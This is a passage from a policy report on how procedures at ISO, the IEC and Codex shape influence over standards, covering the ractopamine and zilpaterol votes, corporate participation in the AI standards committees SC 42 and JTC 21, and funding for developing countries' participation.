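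Countries that wait to help write standards may also miss their chance. In fields where everyone needs compatible products, the first widely used standard can last for decades, and changing it may be too expensive for a country that joins later. The bank therefore advises countries to take part at every stage in priority areas, even when they have limited expertise, and lists digital identity, electronic payments and AI among the technologies to favour. This is in some tension with its advice that low-income countries be more selective, because they have the fewest resources to spare for fast-moving technical committees and now participate least in information technology.

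Countries that write standards also adopt them. The median standards body in a high-income country adopted 433 ISO and IEC standards in 2024, compared with 18 in a low-income country. Rich countries did little to write many of the standards they use, but they have a reasonable chance of noticing the few drafts that would hurt them. A small standards body could get part of that benefit by having one person read new proposals in the country's main export and safety fields, and saving its travel and laboratory money for committees in fields where local conditions differ from those elsewhere.

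## How consensus, drafting and voting rules shift influence

A country that notices a harmful proposal early benefits only if it can still change the text. Its chances depend on procedure, because some stages favour whoever writes the draft and others favour whoever can keep objecting or collect enough votes. ISO and the IEC follow their *Directives, Part 1*, which were recently revised (ISO/IEC, 2026), and Codex follows the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Rules of Procedure*. Such rules show who could steer a text, but there is much less evidence of who has done so.

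### Proposals and first drafts

National bodies, the committee's secretariat, other committees and the more closely involved liaison organisations can propose new work in ISO. The proposer nominates the project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft, or at least an outline of one. The party that most wants a standard therefore often frames it. It may also have a long head start, because a committee can study a "preliminary" item for up to 24 months, and may write an initial draft, before anyone submits a formal proposal. If the chair then shortens the usual ballot, the other national bodies have only eight weeks to vote.

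A proposal passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting support it and at least five of those supporters nominate experts (four in committees with 16 or fewer P-members). A company that works through several national delegations can find five supporters more easily than a consumer group active in one country. On an ordinary project, a national body that votes no must give a written reason or its vote does not count, whereas a yes vote needs no explanation. A body with little time will therefore find it easiest to agree or abstain. When someone proposes a new technical committee, however, ISO requires both sides to justify their votes.

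Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage because everyone else has to argue for changing it. Delegates who treat its clauses as purely technical may give away a market without noticing. *Handbook of Good Practices for Participation in Codex Alimentarius Meetings* (Catalani, 2009) describes the negotiation of the Codex standard for oranges, in which many countries did not want to accept a Brazilian variety whose skin stays green when ripe. Excluding it would have seriously hurt Brazilian growers and given their competitors a windfall. Catalani also warns that a very sensitive test method favours countries that can afford the equipment.

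### Running the committee

The secretariat of an ISO committee draws up the agenda, prepares the drafts, proposes how to handle comments and nominates the committee's chair. ISO gives this role only to a national body that can show it has the resources, which rules out many poorly funded bodies. The chair has no vote, and both the chair and the secretariat must set aside their national positions. A chair can serve for up to nine years, while working group convenors can serve an unlimited number of terms of up to three years each.

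The 2026 rules loosen this control a little. Secretariats should now consider chairs from other countries, and a committee must call for nominations before it appoints or reappoints a convenor. But according to Rossi, the committee does not need a ballot if only one candidate comes forward. An incumbent whose employer pays for their time in the role may face few rivals.

In Codex, the country that hosts a committee appoints its chair and pays its operating costs. The Codex Alimentarius Commission confirms the hosts at every session and can move a committee to another country. The Commission notes that the committee on processed fruits and vegetables recently moved from the United States to South Korea. Both are rich countries. The Commission also elects its own chair and vice-chairs, who serve in a personal capacity. Catalani points out that they are usually officials who report to the government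 that nominated them, so they may not be fully independent.

The best evidence that leaders matter comes from Ingvarson's observational notes on how chairs ran discussions. Nobody seems to have compared similar standards written under different secretariats, the obvious way to test whether leadership changes the text.

### Work between meetings

Codex committees usually meet for a few days at a time, so much of the drafting takes place in electronic working groups. A lead country circulates a text, collects comments and reports to the committee. In describing a 2024 handbook for these groups, FAO presents them as a way for members and observers who may not attend meetings to contribute. The groups save participants the airfare, but they also leave the lead country to turn dozens of comments into one draft.

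In May 2026, the Codex Alimentarius Commission listed 53 active groups, not counting one duplicate entry. The United States led 12 of them, more than any other member, including groups on allergen labelling, food fraud and foods for older infants and young children. Egypt and Senegal were the only African countries that led any, although Kenya co-hosted seven. At least 36 groups worked only in English.

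The United States also leads the group that is revising the guidelines on working groups, with Panama and Spain as co-hosts. Some country has to volunteer, and a one-sided draft would probably meet resistance in the full committee, so this is not evidence of manipulation. But a country that cannot follow several months of technical discussion in English will first see the draft after others have settled most of the wording.

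ISO's working groups are harder to enter. Only registered experts appointed by a national body or a liaison organisation can take part. A convenor can invite a guest to two meetings at most, so an independent scientist cannot stay for a whole project without such an appointment. A committee may limit the number of experts each country sends, but those experts could all work for companies. P-members that repeatedly miss meetings and have no experts in the work, or that fail to vote, can be reduced to observing members and must then wait 12 months before they can regain their status.

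### Comments and consensus

An ISO committee must respond to every comment on a draft, though it doesn't have to accept any. After consulting the chair and the project leader, the secretariat proposes to discuss the comments at a meeting, circulate a revised draft or move to the enquiry vote. If it proposes a revised draft or a vote, it must record what it did with each comment. Any two P-members can then force a discussion by objecting within eight weeks. This right helps a small minority only if its members read the secretariat's responses and can defend their comments at the meeting. Most members of the IEC's television committee had submitted no comments, so they had no responses of their own to contest.

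ISO's definition of consensus depends on what counts as sustained opposition. The Directives define this as views expressed at minuted meetings, maintained by an important part of the interests concerned, and incompatible with the committee's consensus. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned and whether the opposition qualifies. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but sustained opposition "is not akin to a right to veto". The leaders may record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can then appeal.

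This definition favours participants who can attend every meeting. A small national body may submit a written comment, have it rejected and be unable to afford to repeat the objection at the next meeting, while a company's engineer can raise the same point for three years. The Directives also discourage national bodies from bringing substantial new comments to a meeting, because other delegations have had no chance to consult at home. This is fair to those who are absent, but it penalises a national body that needed longer to find an expert.

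Codex's Rules of Procedure do not define consensus. The chair sums up the discussion, and a delegation that disagrees has to speak up at the session. Committees do not vote on standards, so a dispute can come to a vote only in the Commission.

Defenders of consensus reply that it lets a small group acting for the public stop a bad text that a majority would pass. Minorities have caused long delays in Codex. Limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, were still on hold in 2012, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). In 2011, a lack of consensus prevented Codex from adopting limits for ractopamine, which makes pigs and cattle leaner.

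But the opponents of ractopamine included the European Union and China, which are both powerful. A consumer group has much less power to block a text. In Codex it is an observer, not a member, so the chair does not need its agreement. In ISO, leaders should not assume that a liaison organisation's refusal to back a draft amounts to sustained opposition. To stop a text, such a group normally has to persuade at least one government or national body, and preferably several.

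Blocking a text by withholding consensus also helps only those who are better off without it, whether they are health officials opposing a lax standard or companies opposing a strict one. Importing countries that wanted to keep ractopamine out gained from the delay because there was no Codex limit for their bans to conflict with. A deadlock over front-of-package labels would have suited the opponents of mandatory schemes.

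### The ISO vote in numbers

Once the committee's leaders find consensus, ISO puts the enquiry draft to a 12-week vote by correspondence, in which bodies outside the committee can take part too. The draft passes only if two conditions hold:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against

Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against without technical comments. Suppose that 30 P-members and nobody else respond, with 20 voting yes, 8 voting no and 2 abstaining. Of the 28 votes cast, 20 (71.4%) are in favour, which passes the two-thirds test. But 8 (28.6%) are against, which is over the limit, so the draft fails. Some of these assumptions differ in the other rows of the table.

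| Votes | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members: 20 yes, 8 no, 2 abstain | 71.4% | 28.6% | Fails |
| The same, but two of the no votes lack technical comments | 76.9% | 23.1% | Passes |
| As in the first row, plus 4 yes votes from outside the committee | 71.4% | 25.0% | Passes |
| P-members: 18 yes, 10 no; outside the committee: 15 yes | 64.3% | 23.3% | Fails |

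When only P-members vote, a draft effectively needs 75% support, because the one-quarter limit is always stricter than the two-thirds test. The two-thirds test matters when other countries vote too, because it keeps them from passing a draft that more than a third of the committee's voting P-members oppose. Other countries' votes can also carry a draft that would otherwise fail, as in the third row, or help to defeat one.

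These rules give power to an organised minority of countries, since eight bodies out of 28 are enough to stop a draft. They give less power to a body without the technical staff to justify a no vote. This is consistent with voting in the IEC, where rich countries cast nearly all the votes against drafts. ISO encourages bodies without expert input to abstain. That is sensible advice for an individual ballot, but when a body that has doubts about a draft abstains instead of voting no, it is harder for opponents to reach a quarter of the votes.

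A national body also cannot make its yes vote conditional on a change. If it wants the change badly enough, it has to vote no and use that vote to bargain. The enquiry vote is the last good chance to do this. The later vote on the final draft uses the same thresholds, but the committee can no longer make technical changes, and ISO keeps any comments for the next revision.

While a ballot is open, members are not allowed to formally discuss the draft at official meetings or circulate their positions through ISO's tools. Companies and countries with good private contacts can still talk to one another, but a small body has fewer ways to learn who shares its concerns.

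When several committees share a project, the lead committee has an extra advantage. Under a 2026 resolution summarised by the Japanese Standards Association, only the lead committee's P-members count towards the two-thirds test. The choice of lead committee can therefore affect the result before anyone has written a draft.

### Two close votes in Codex

The Codex Commission can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. In areas where it has authority, the European Union can vote on its members' behalf, casting one vote for each member country present. The Commission can also decide to vote in secret.

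In July 1995, the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted standards for five growth hormones in beef by secret ballot, with 33 votes for, 29 against and seven abstentions. It had declined to adopt them in 1991. FAO and WHO's expert committee on food additives and veterinary drugs had concluded that residues posed no health risk if farmers used the hormones properly. The United States and other exporters supported the standards. The European Community, which had banned the hormones, doubted that they were safe and that farmers would always use them properly.

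The experts' conclusion was the same for both decisions, but the legal consequences differed because the SPS Agreement had come into force in January 1995. The United States began its WTO case against the European ban a year later. The Community kept the ban after losing in 1998, and the United States and Canada imposed punitive tariffs in 1999. A 2009 settlement with the United States opened a quota for beef from untreated cattle. The vote strengthened exporters' legal case but did not open the European market to the beef that the standards covered.

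At the same 1995 session, the Commission adopted principles on the role of science in its decisions. Under one of them, members who agree on the necessary level of health protection but differ on other considerations may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption. This makes standards easier to adopt, but it works poorly when an exporter can still use a standard against a country that declined it.

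The ractopamine dispute followed a similar course. After the failure in 2011, the US trade representative's office said in a statement that political considerations should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority. In July 2012 the Commission adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

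Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines supported the limits alongside the United States, according to The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012), so the vote did not simply divide exporters from importers or rich countries from poor ones. Roughly 40 of Codex's about 185 member countries neither voted nor abstained, and two more votes against the limits would have produced a tie. Global Farmer Network, which supported the limits, noted that the missing votes could also have enlarged the majority.

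The limits are 10 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney (3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*). The joint expert committee had set an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for an adult who weighs 60 kilograms. If that adult ate 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney in one day, all at the limit, the total would be:

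3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms

This is about a fifth of the acceptable intake. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority challenged the acceptable intake itself, objecting that the evidence on the human heart came from a study of six healthy men, too few to establish a safe level. China was also concerned that its people eat more pig organs than Americans do. The margin looks comfortable if the expert committee's figure is right, but collecting more data on people would have been a better way to settle the disagreement than voting.

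Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada. Those interests explain why exporters wanted the limit, but they do not show that a company changed any government's vote.

The vote did not persuade the largest opponents, though the standard helped where a government was already inclined to open its market. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that in October 2012 the EU's agriculture ministers deplored the adoption of the limits by a simple majority and stressed that the EU still banned both the drug and meat from treated animals. China also kept its ban, and some large American pork producers later gave up ractopamine so that they could sell there. Taiwan, which is not a member of Codex, accepted beef with residues up to the Codex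 limit later in 2012.

### After ractopamine

The Commission has since used votes to settle a dispute over zilpaterol, another growth promoter for cattle. In 2022 the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe were among those supporting the proposed limits, while the EU, the United Kingdom, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China opposed them (Food Safety News' *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines; other standards debated* (2023)). The supporters won a vote to advance the text to Step 5. They then lost a vote to suspend the rules for that session so that the text could go straight to the final step (University of Reading, 2022). Suspending a rule takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so a minority too small to defeat the limits could still secure another year of comments.

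Steve Wearne, who chaired the Codex Alimentarius Commission, was from the United Kingdom, which opposed the zilpaterol limits. About a week before the 2023 session, he published a letter explaining how he would conduct the discussion. He also reported that members were impatient to resolve the issue. The Commission voted first on whether to proceed and then adopted the limits, according to Food Law News' *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2023). Wearne could have looked for reasons to delay if he had wanted to help his own government. One case cannot show that chairs are generally impartial, but announcing the procedure in advance at least gave every delegation time to prepare.

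FAO (2023) dates the adoption of the zilpaterol limits to 28 November 2023, the same day the Commission adopted the follow-up formula standard with every delegation's support. Votes on growth promoters have evidently not stopped members from agreeing on other subjects, but they may have reduced trust in the resulting limits, since the EU and several other members opposed zilpaterol to the end.

### Does voting or consensus protect weaker parties better?

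A vote gives Ghana the same weight as the United States. A secret ballot protects a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also hides the delegation's choice from its own parliament and press. Consensus protects a country from losing a close vote, but its objection may count for little unless the country has the staff to keep raising it.

The size of the required majority can decide whether a standard passes. Both of the close Codex votes would have failed under ISO's rules, since 47% of the votes cast in 1995 and 49% in 2012 were against. A higher threshold would have protected the opponents from a standard that exporters could use against them. But it would also have let a minority led by large importers keep poorer exporters waiting indefinitely for a limit that the scientific advisers considered safe.

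How members vote may matter even more to the poorest countries. In Codex, a government needs a delegate in the room to vote, whereas an ISO member body can vote from home after consulting for several weeks. For a country that can't attend regularly, a postal ballot with a high threshold offers better protection than either consensus in a meeting or a simple majority of those present. The main weakness of ISO's ballot is that members must give a technical reason to vote no. ISO could reduce that problem by helping small bodies write their comments, while keeping the requirement because it makes objections useful to the people revising the draft.

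## Who writes the standards for artificial intelligence

ISO's rules on drafting, consensus and voting also govern SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence. CEN and CENELEC founded a European counterpart, JTC 21, in June 2021. The two committees share some experts and some texts, but companies have more at stake in JTC 21 because those that follow its standards can be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

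### What the two committees write

By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public quality portal. The standards define terms, describe good training data and give methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce so that more groups can follow the work, describes a joint working group's series on testing AI systems. In late 2025 the group was drafting one part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and another on judging the output of systems that answer written prompts.

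Company employees hold many of SC 42's leading posts. In January 2025, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led working groups, as did a consultant who had worked for Microsoft for 17 years. These details come from *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU.

Poor countries probably have little say in SC 42, since the World Bank found them almost absent from ISO's committees on information technology and related fields. However, those committees cover many other subjects, and AI may attract a wider range of countries than most of them do. Distance is a problem even for well-connected European groups. The ETUC newsletter reported on SC 42's October 2025 plenary meeting in Sydney from the meeting's documents because none of its writers could attend.

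The Danish national body runs JTC 21's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Hallensleben (2025), who has chaired the committee, lists five working groups, on strategy, operations, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity. The Commission asked for standards on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in education, in the workplace or by courts. The Act deals with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, mainly through a separate code of practice.

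The Act requires the remaining risk to people's rights to be "acceptable" and a system's accuracy to be "appropriate". *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that the Act does not say how much risk or accuracy that means. JTC 21 has to give these words a testable meaning or leave each company to interpret them. Since most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, a vague standard would give them a good deal of freedom.

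By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development. It had finished only one of the main standards for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Those on risk management, human oversight, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still drafts, although the Commission had wanted the whole set in 2025. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

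### From SC 42 into European law

In late 2024 more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO and IEC texts, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's analysis of the committee's published progress chart. Seven of the international texts listed an editor, and six of the seven editors came from companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. European consumer and trade union groups with a guaranteed place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend SC 42, so they may not see a text until companies have shaped it.

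Companies have not always succeeded by this route. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in SC 42 and then handled it in JTC 21. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 the quality management standard for the AI Act. Hallensleben objected on the record that the standard deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products. The Commission, which reviews the drafts, also found the standard unsuitable because it mainly addresses risk to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights.

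JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year. Companies had controlled much of the process in SC 42 but did not get the result they reportedly wanted in Europe. They may still have got part of what they wanted, because the experts agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line and keep whatever fitted. Comparing the two texts would show how much of ISO/IEC 42001 they kept.

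### Two counts of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the participants in JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts what experts may reveal about one another. According to the European Commission, even the list on the committee's internal platform gives only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy, and the latest result of its complaint is the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

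Two counts of JTC 21's members appear to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people described, by themselves or others, as involved in the committee. The Commission relies on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
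| When | Published in January 2025 | Questionnaire of March 2025, cited in 2026 |
| Method | Online profiles of 143 people | Members' own answers |
| Corporations | 54 (38%) | – |
| Consultancies | 24 (17%) | – |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 (16%) | – |
| Civil society | 13 (9%) | – |
| Everyone else | 29 (20%) | – |
| Main result | Corporations and consultancies make up 55% | Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half |

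The European Commission's account has changed. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It had no official figures then, and still had none a year later, when it cited the questionnaire. The committee may have become more diverse in the meantime, but differences in method could also explain the change.

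The main problem with Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 people is that it is incomplete. The Commission says that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts at the time. If it had exactly 200, including everyone in the sample, the share working for a corporation or consultancy would be 39% if none of the missing 57 did and 67.5% if all of them did. The real range is wider because the number of members is uncertain. Hallensleben gave a figure of about 200 in November 2025, but CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that more than 300 experts took part in a plenary meeting in May of that year. With 300 members, the share could be anywhere from 26% to 78%.

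People who mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't. Consultants can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain much less from doing so. Some companies may ask their staff to be discreet, which would bias the list in the other direction. Corporate Europe Observatory nonetheless sees no reason to assume a bias. Several people involved in the work told it that its list seemed accurate, though it could not confirm every membership.

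The questionnaire avoids some of these problems because it went to the members themselves, but its results depend on who answered. They are on a platform open only to members and a few officials, and the Commission has not given the number of replies. A task group led by ETUC ran the survey, and people who care about inclusiveness were perhaps more likely to fill it in. For example, if a committee had 110 members from industry and 90 others, and 40% of the industry members and 60% of the others replied, the survey would receive 44 replies from industry and 54 from the others. The others would then appear to hold 55% of the seats when they hold 45%.

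Differences in classification could account for the rest of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 29 people outside its four named groups, presumably including staff of public authorities and standards bodies. If all 29 count as non-industry, along with the academics and civil society, the non-industry total is 65 out of 143, or 45%. The Commission's majority also includes "independents". A self-employed consultant might well choose that label, while an outsider would list them under consultancies. Reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants as independents would raise the non-industry total to 72, just over half.

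The two counts may cover different groups. The questionnaire covered working group members and the interests they represented, whereas an online profile shows an employer and may belong to someone who attends only plenary meetings or has already left. Both results are compatible with a committee in which corporations and consultancies hold roughly half the seats and who has the majority depends on how consultants are classified. That would resemble ISO's environmental management committee, where industry, consultants and registrars together made up 50% of participants. Civil society appears to be better represented in JTC 21, at 9% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample compared with 3% of the ISO committee.

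### Who holds the votes and the posts

National bodies, not individual experts, vote on JTC 21's drafts, so the makeup of the national mirror committees may matter more than either count. A few national bodies publish lists of their committee members, which makes these figures more reliable than those from a LinkedIn search. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the French committee's members came from industry, 4% came from civil society, and 18% were academics and researchers. More than half of the British committee's 89 members also came from industry, and two came from civil society. Industry supplied 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members, and more branches of Philips took part than civil society organisations.

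Even membership lists can be misleading, because many members do little. An officer of one national AI committee, who asked not to be named, said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, a list of the people who do the writing would be more informative than a full membership list.

Public-interest groups hold some important posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, with a co-chair from ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards. ANEC also has experts in every working group. Neither ETUC nor ANEC has a vote. They can persuade other experts during drafting, but if a draft goes against them, they need a national body to oppose it.

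Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed at home, not their employer's, but they have some discretion. One anonymous expert said that a delegate could abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object". Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting may create goodwill, but nobody has linked either event to a change in a draft.

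### One company, several delegations

A multinational can join the national standards body of every European country where it has a branch, then send staff to JTC 21 through several of them. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts defending comments by colleagues from the same company who represented other countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard setting, said a large company's strategy would be to send its best people to Germany and France, "and then echo everywhere".

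An anonymous expert with long experience of AI standards described people from seven countries raising their hands at the same time and voicing very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until the expert realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier's on-the-record account makes the practice credible, but the figure of seven countries comes from this one source.

The tactic is probably most effective in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves or their companies but others in the meeting hear only their names and countries. If seven employees of one company object, each from a different country, a convenor trying to judge consensus may mistake a single interest for broad opposition. At the voting stage, the company still has to win over each mirror committee separately.

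Consultants make it even harder to tell whose interests an expert represents. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people in JTC 21, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office. This allegation rests entirely on anonymous testimony, but the companies would have trouble disproving it because outsiders have no list of the consultants' clients.

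Shrishak also described how company documents become draft standards. A project often begins with no text and an open call for contributions. A large company can offer its internal policy on, for example, managing risk, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The committee gets a text that someone has already used, which may well be better than one that volunteers write from scratch, but other members must then argue for each departure from it. Checking whether this happened with a particular standard would require comparing the company's policy with the first draft and the adopted text, and outsiders normally see only the adopted text.

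Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people and chose what to quote. Apart from the committee's chair and vice-chair, the people it names mostly work for public-interest groups, which have reason to complain about companies. This makes the remarks of the chair, Hallensleben, especially useful. He said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. An anonymous expert went further and blamed lobbying by technology companies for the many SC 42 texts that contain only recommendations.

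### What the interview studies add

Academic and policy researchers have reached similar conclusions about resources. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna interviewed experts in JTC 21 and ran a workshop for civil society organisations. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, estimated that one standard takes between two and ten hours a month, with the most time needed when the group is settling comments. Six standards at that stage would take 60 hours a month, more than a third of a full-time job. People also have to attend nearly every meeting from early on for others to take them seriously later.

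The rules for joining exclude some groups. To take part as a liaison, an organisation needs representatives in at least four member countries, and fewer than a quarter of the organisations Galvagna surveyed met this condition. Her interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, ForHumanity, which specialises in auditing AI. Representation has since improved. ETUC reports that the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies, were also at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, and that people from the research group SaferAI attended in national delegations. EU grants pay for part of this participation.

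Companies are not responsible for all under-representation in standard setting. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC asked a coalition of 15 civil society groups, all specialists in AI policy, how to reword ambiguous requirements in the Act, and none of them replied. Trade unionists told Galvagna that their colleagues cared more about standards that directly affect workplaces. Both cases fit the earlier definition of under-representation, and there is no sign that industry caused them, though companies can still benefit. The study drew on few people and dates from March 2023, when much of the drafting had yet to begin.

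*From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis (Gornet, 2025), includes interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tended to work in teams because they could afford to, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money. A team can divide several working groups among its members and compare notes afterwards, whereas someone working alone has to choose which meetings to attend. In a related interview study, Gornet and Herman (2024) found that experts from different kinds of organisation had different experiences but agreed that the process was hard to understand and that too few people could do the work.

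Gornet also offers an explanation for weak standards that does not involve capture. Standards organisations avoid hard choices about values by staying general, so the planned standard on trustworthy AI may largely repeat existing ethical principles and legal requirements. Galvagna likewise found that JTC 21 avoided interpreting human rights law. An engineer may reasonably feel unqualified to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. Companies that prefer freedom to firm requirements benefit from a vague standard even if they did not ask for one, so vagueness alone does not show that industry influenced the wording.

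### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. On 30 September the boards that oversee technical work in CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the requested standards. Two weeks later they changed how the committee would finish the most delayed drafts and how it could publish standards.

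| Stage | Usual procedure | October 2025 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The working group writes the text | Small groups of already active experts finish six delayed drafts, and the working groups receive them for information and final comments |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote, and the public can comment through them | No change |
| Comments from the enquiry | The committee resolves them before the final vote | If the enquiry vote is positive and the final vote is skipped, they wait for the next edition |
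| Final vote | National bodies vote again | The committee can publish without it after a positive enquiry vote |

The last two changes weaken the position of a national body that broadly supports a draft but wants one part corrected. For example, it might like a standard on bias but think the test overlooks disabled people. Under the usual procedure, it can vote yes at the enquiry, ask for a correction, and vote no at the end if the committee ignores the request. Under the October measures, its yes vote at the enquiry may help to publish the uncorrected text. Voting no at the enquiry is safer, but it may delay a standard the body mostly wants.

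MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the normal process. They said that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects where values matter most. The objectors had been leading the drafting, so they were partly defending their own role, but they also knew the texts well enough to see what a rushed version might leave out.

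CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They said that they aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, that demand was urgent, and that they had consulted the recognised public-interest groups. They also said that the working groups would still see each draft, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that JTC 21 would start preparing the next edition immediately after publication. Correcting a standard in the next edition is less useful than correcting it before publication, because companies could already be building their compliance systems around the first edition.

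People disagree about why the work was late. The Commission told the Copenhagen plenary that the main cause was a shortage of technical expertise, and it supported the measures. Slides published by the Council of the EU list the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep it at the international level, but no document has confirmed this. A small group of experienced people would be a sensible remedy for a shortage of expertise, but if the experts disagreed about values, a smaller group could finish sooner only by excluding some of their views.

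Choosing drafting groups from "already-active experts" could increase or reduce industry's influence. Large companies can afford to keep people active, so their staff may well make up a larger share of such a group than of the full committee. But long disputes also favour those who can afford to continue them, so shortening them could reduce industry's advantage. In December 2025 the working group on risk management was still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and a small charity cannot follow many such requests. The names and employers of the people in the drafting groups would help to show which effect was stronger.

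The main argument for haste soon became much weaker. On 19 November 2025, about a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support were ready, and the EU later set the new dates in law. CEN and CENELEC could not have counted on this in October. But with the first deadline now in December 2027, they have more time to resolve comments before publishing. EN 18286, the only main standard that JTC 21 had finished by July 2026, did not come from a fast-track drafting group. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began.

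## Funding and balancing participation: what has worked

Committees such as JTC 21 can argue over a draft for years, and small charities and poor countries often give up before large companies do. Donors have paid for travel and training to keep these groups involved, ISO has paired richer countries with poorer ones, and some organisations limit the seats that one interest can hold. Any of these measures can bring more of the missing groups to meetings without getting them to contribute much, and even when they contribute a good deal, the text may not change.

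### Paying for travel to Codex

FAO and WHO set up the Codex Trust Fund to help developing countries, and countries moving to a market economy, take part in Codex. Between 2004 and 2015 it paid for 2,359 participants to attend meetings and for more than 1,100 to receive training, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. The fund relied on voluntary contributions from governments. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* reports that it sought $40 million for its first 12 years but received $18 million, from 15 member states. The amount received equals about $7,600 for each person who attended a meeting, although some of it paid for training and administration.

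FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010) explains how the fund divided its money.

| Countries | Share of the fund | Years of support |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed and other low-income | 60% | 7 |
| Lower-middle-income | 30% | 5 |
| Upper-middle-income | 10% | 3 or 4 |

Latin American governments said this formula discriminated against their region, where more and more countries were losing eligibility although they were still developing. WHO's representative replied that donors had given money on these terms. The governments also complained that late travel approvals had repeatedly doubled the price of flights.

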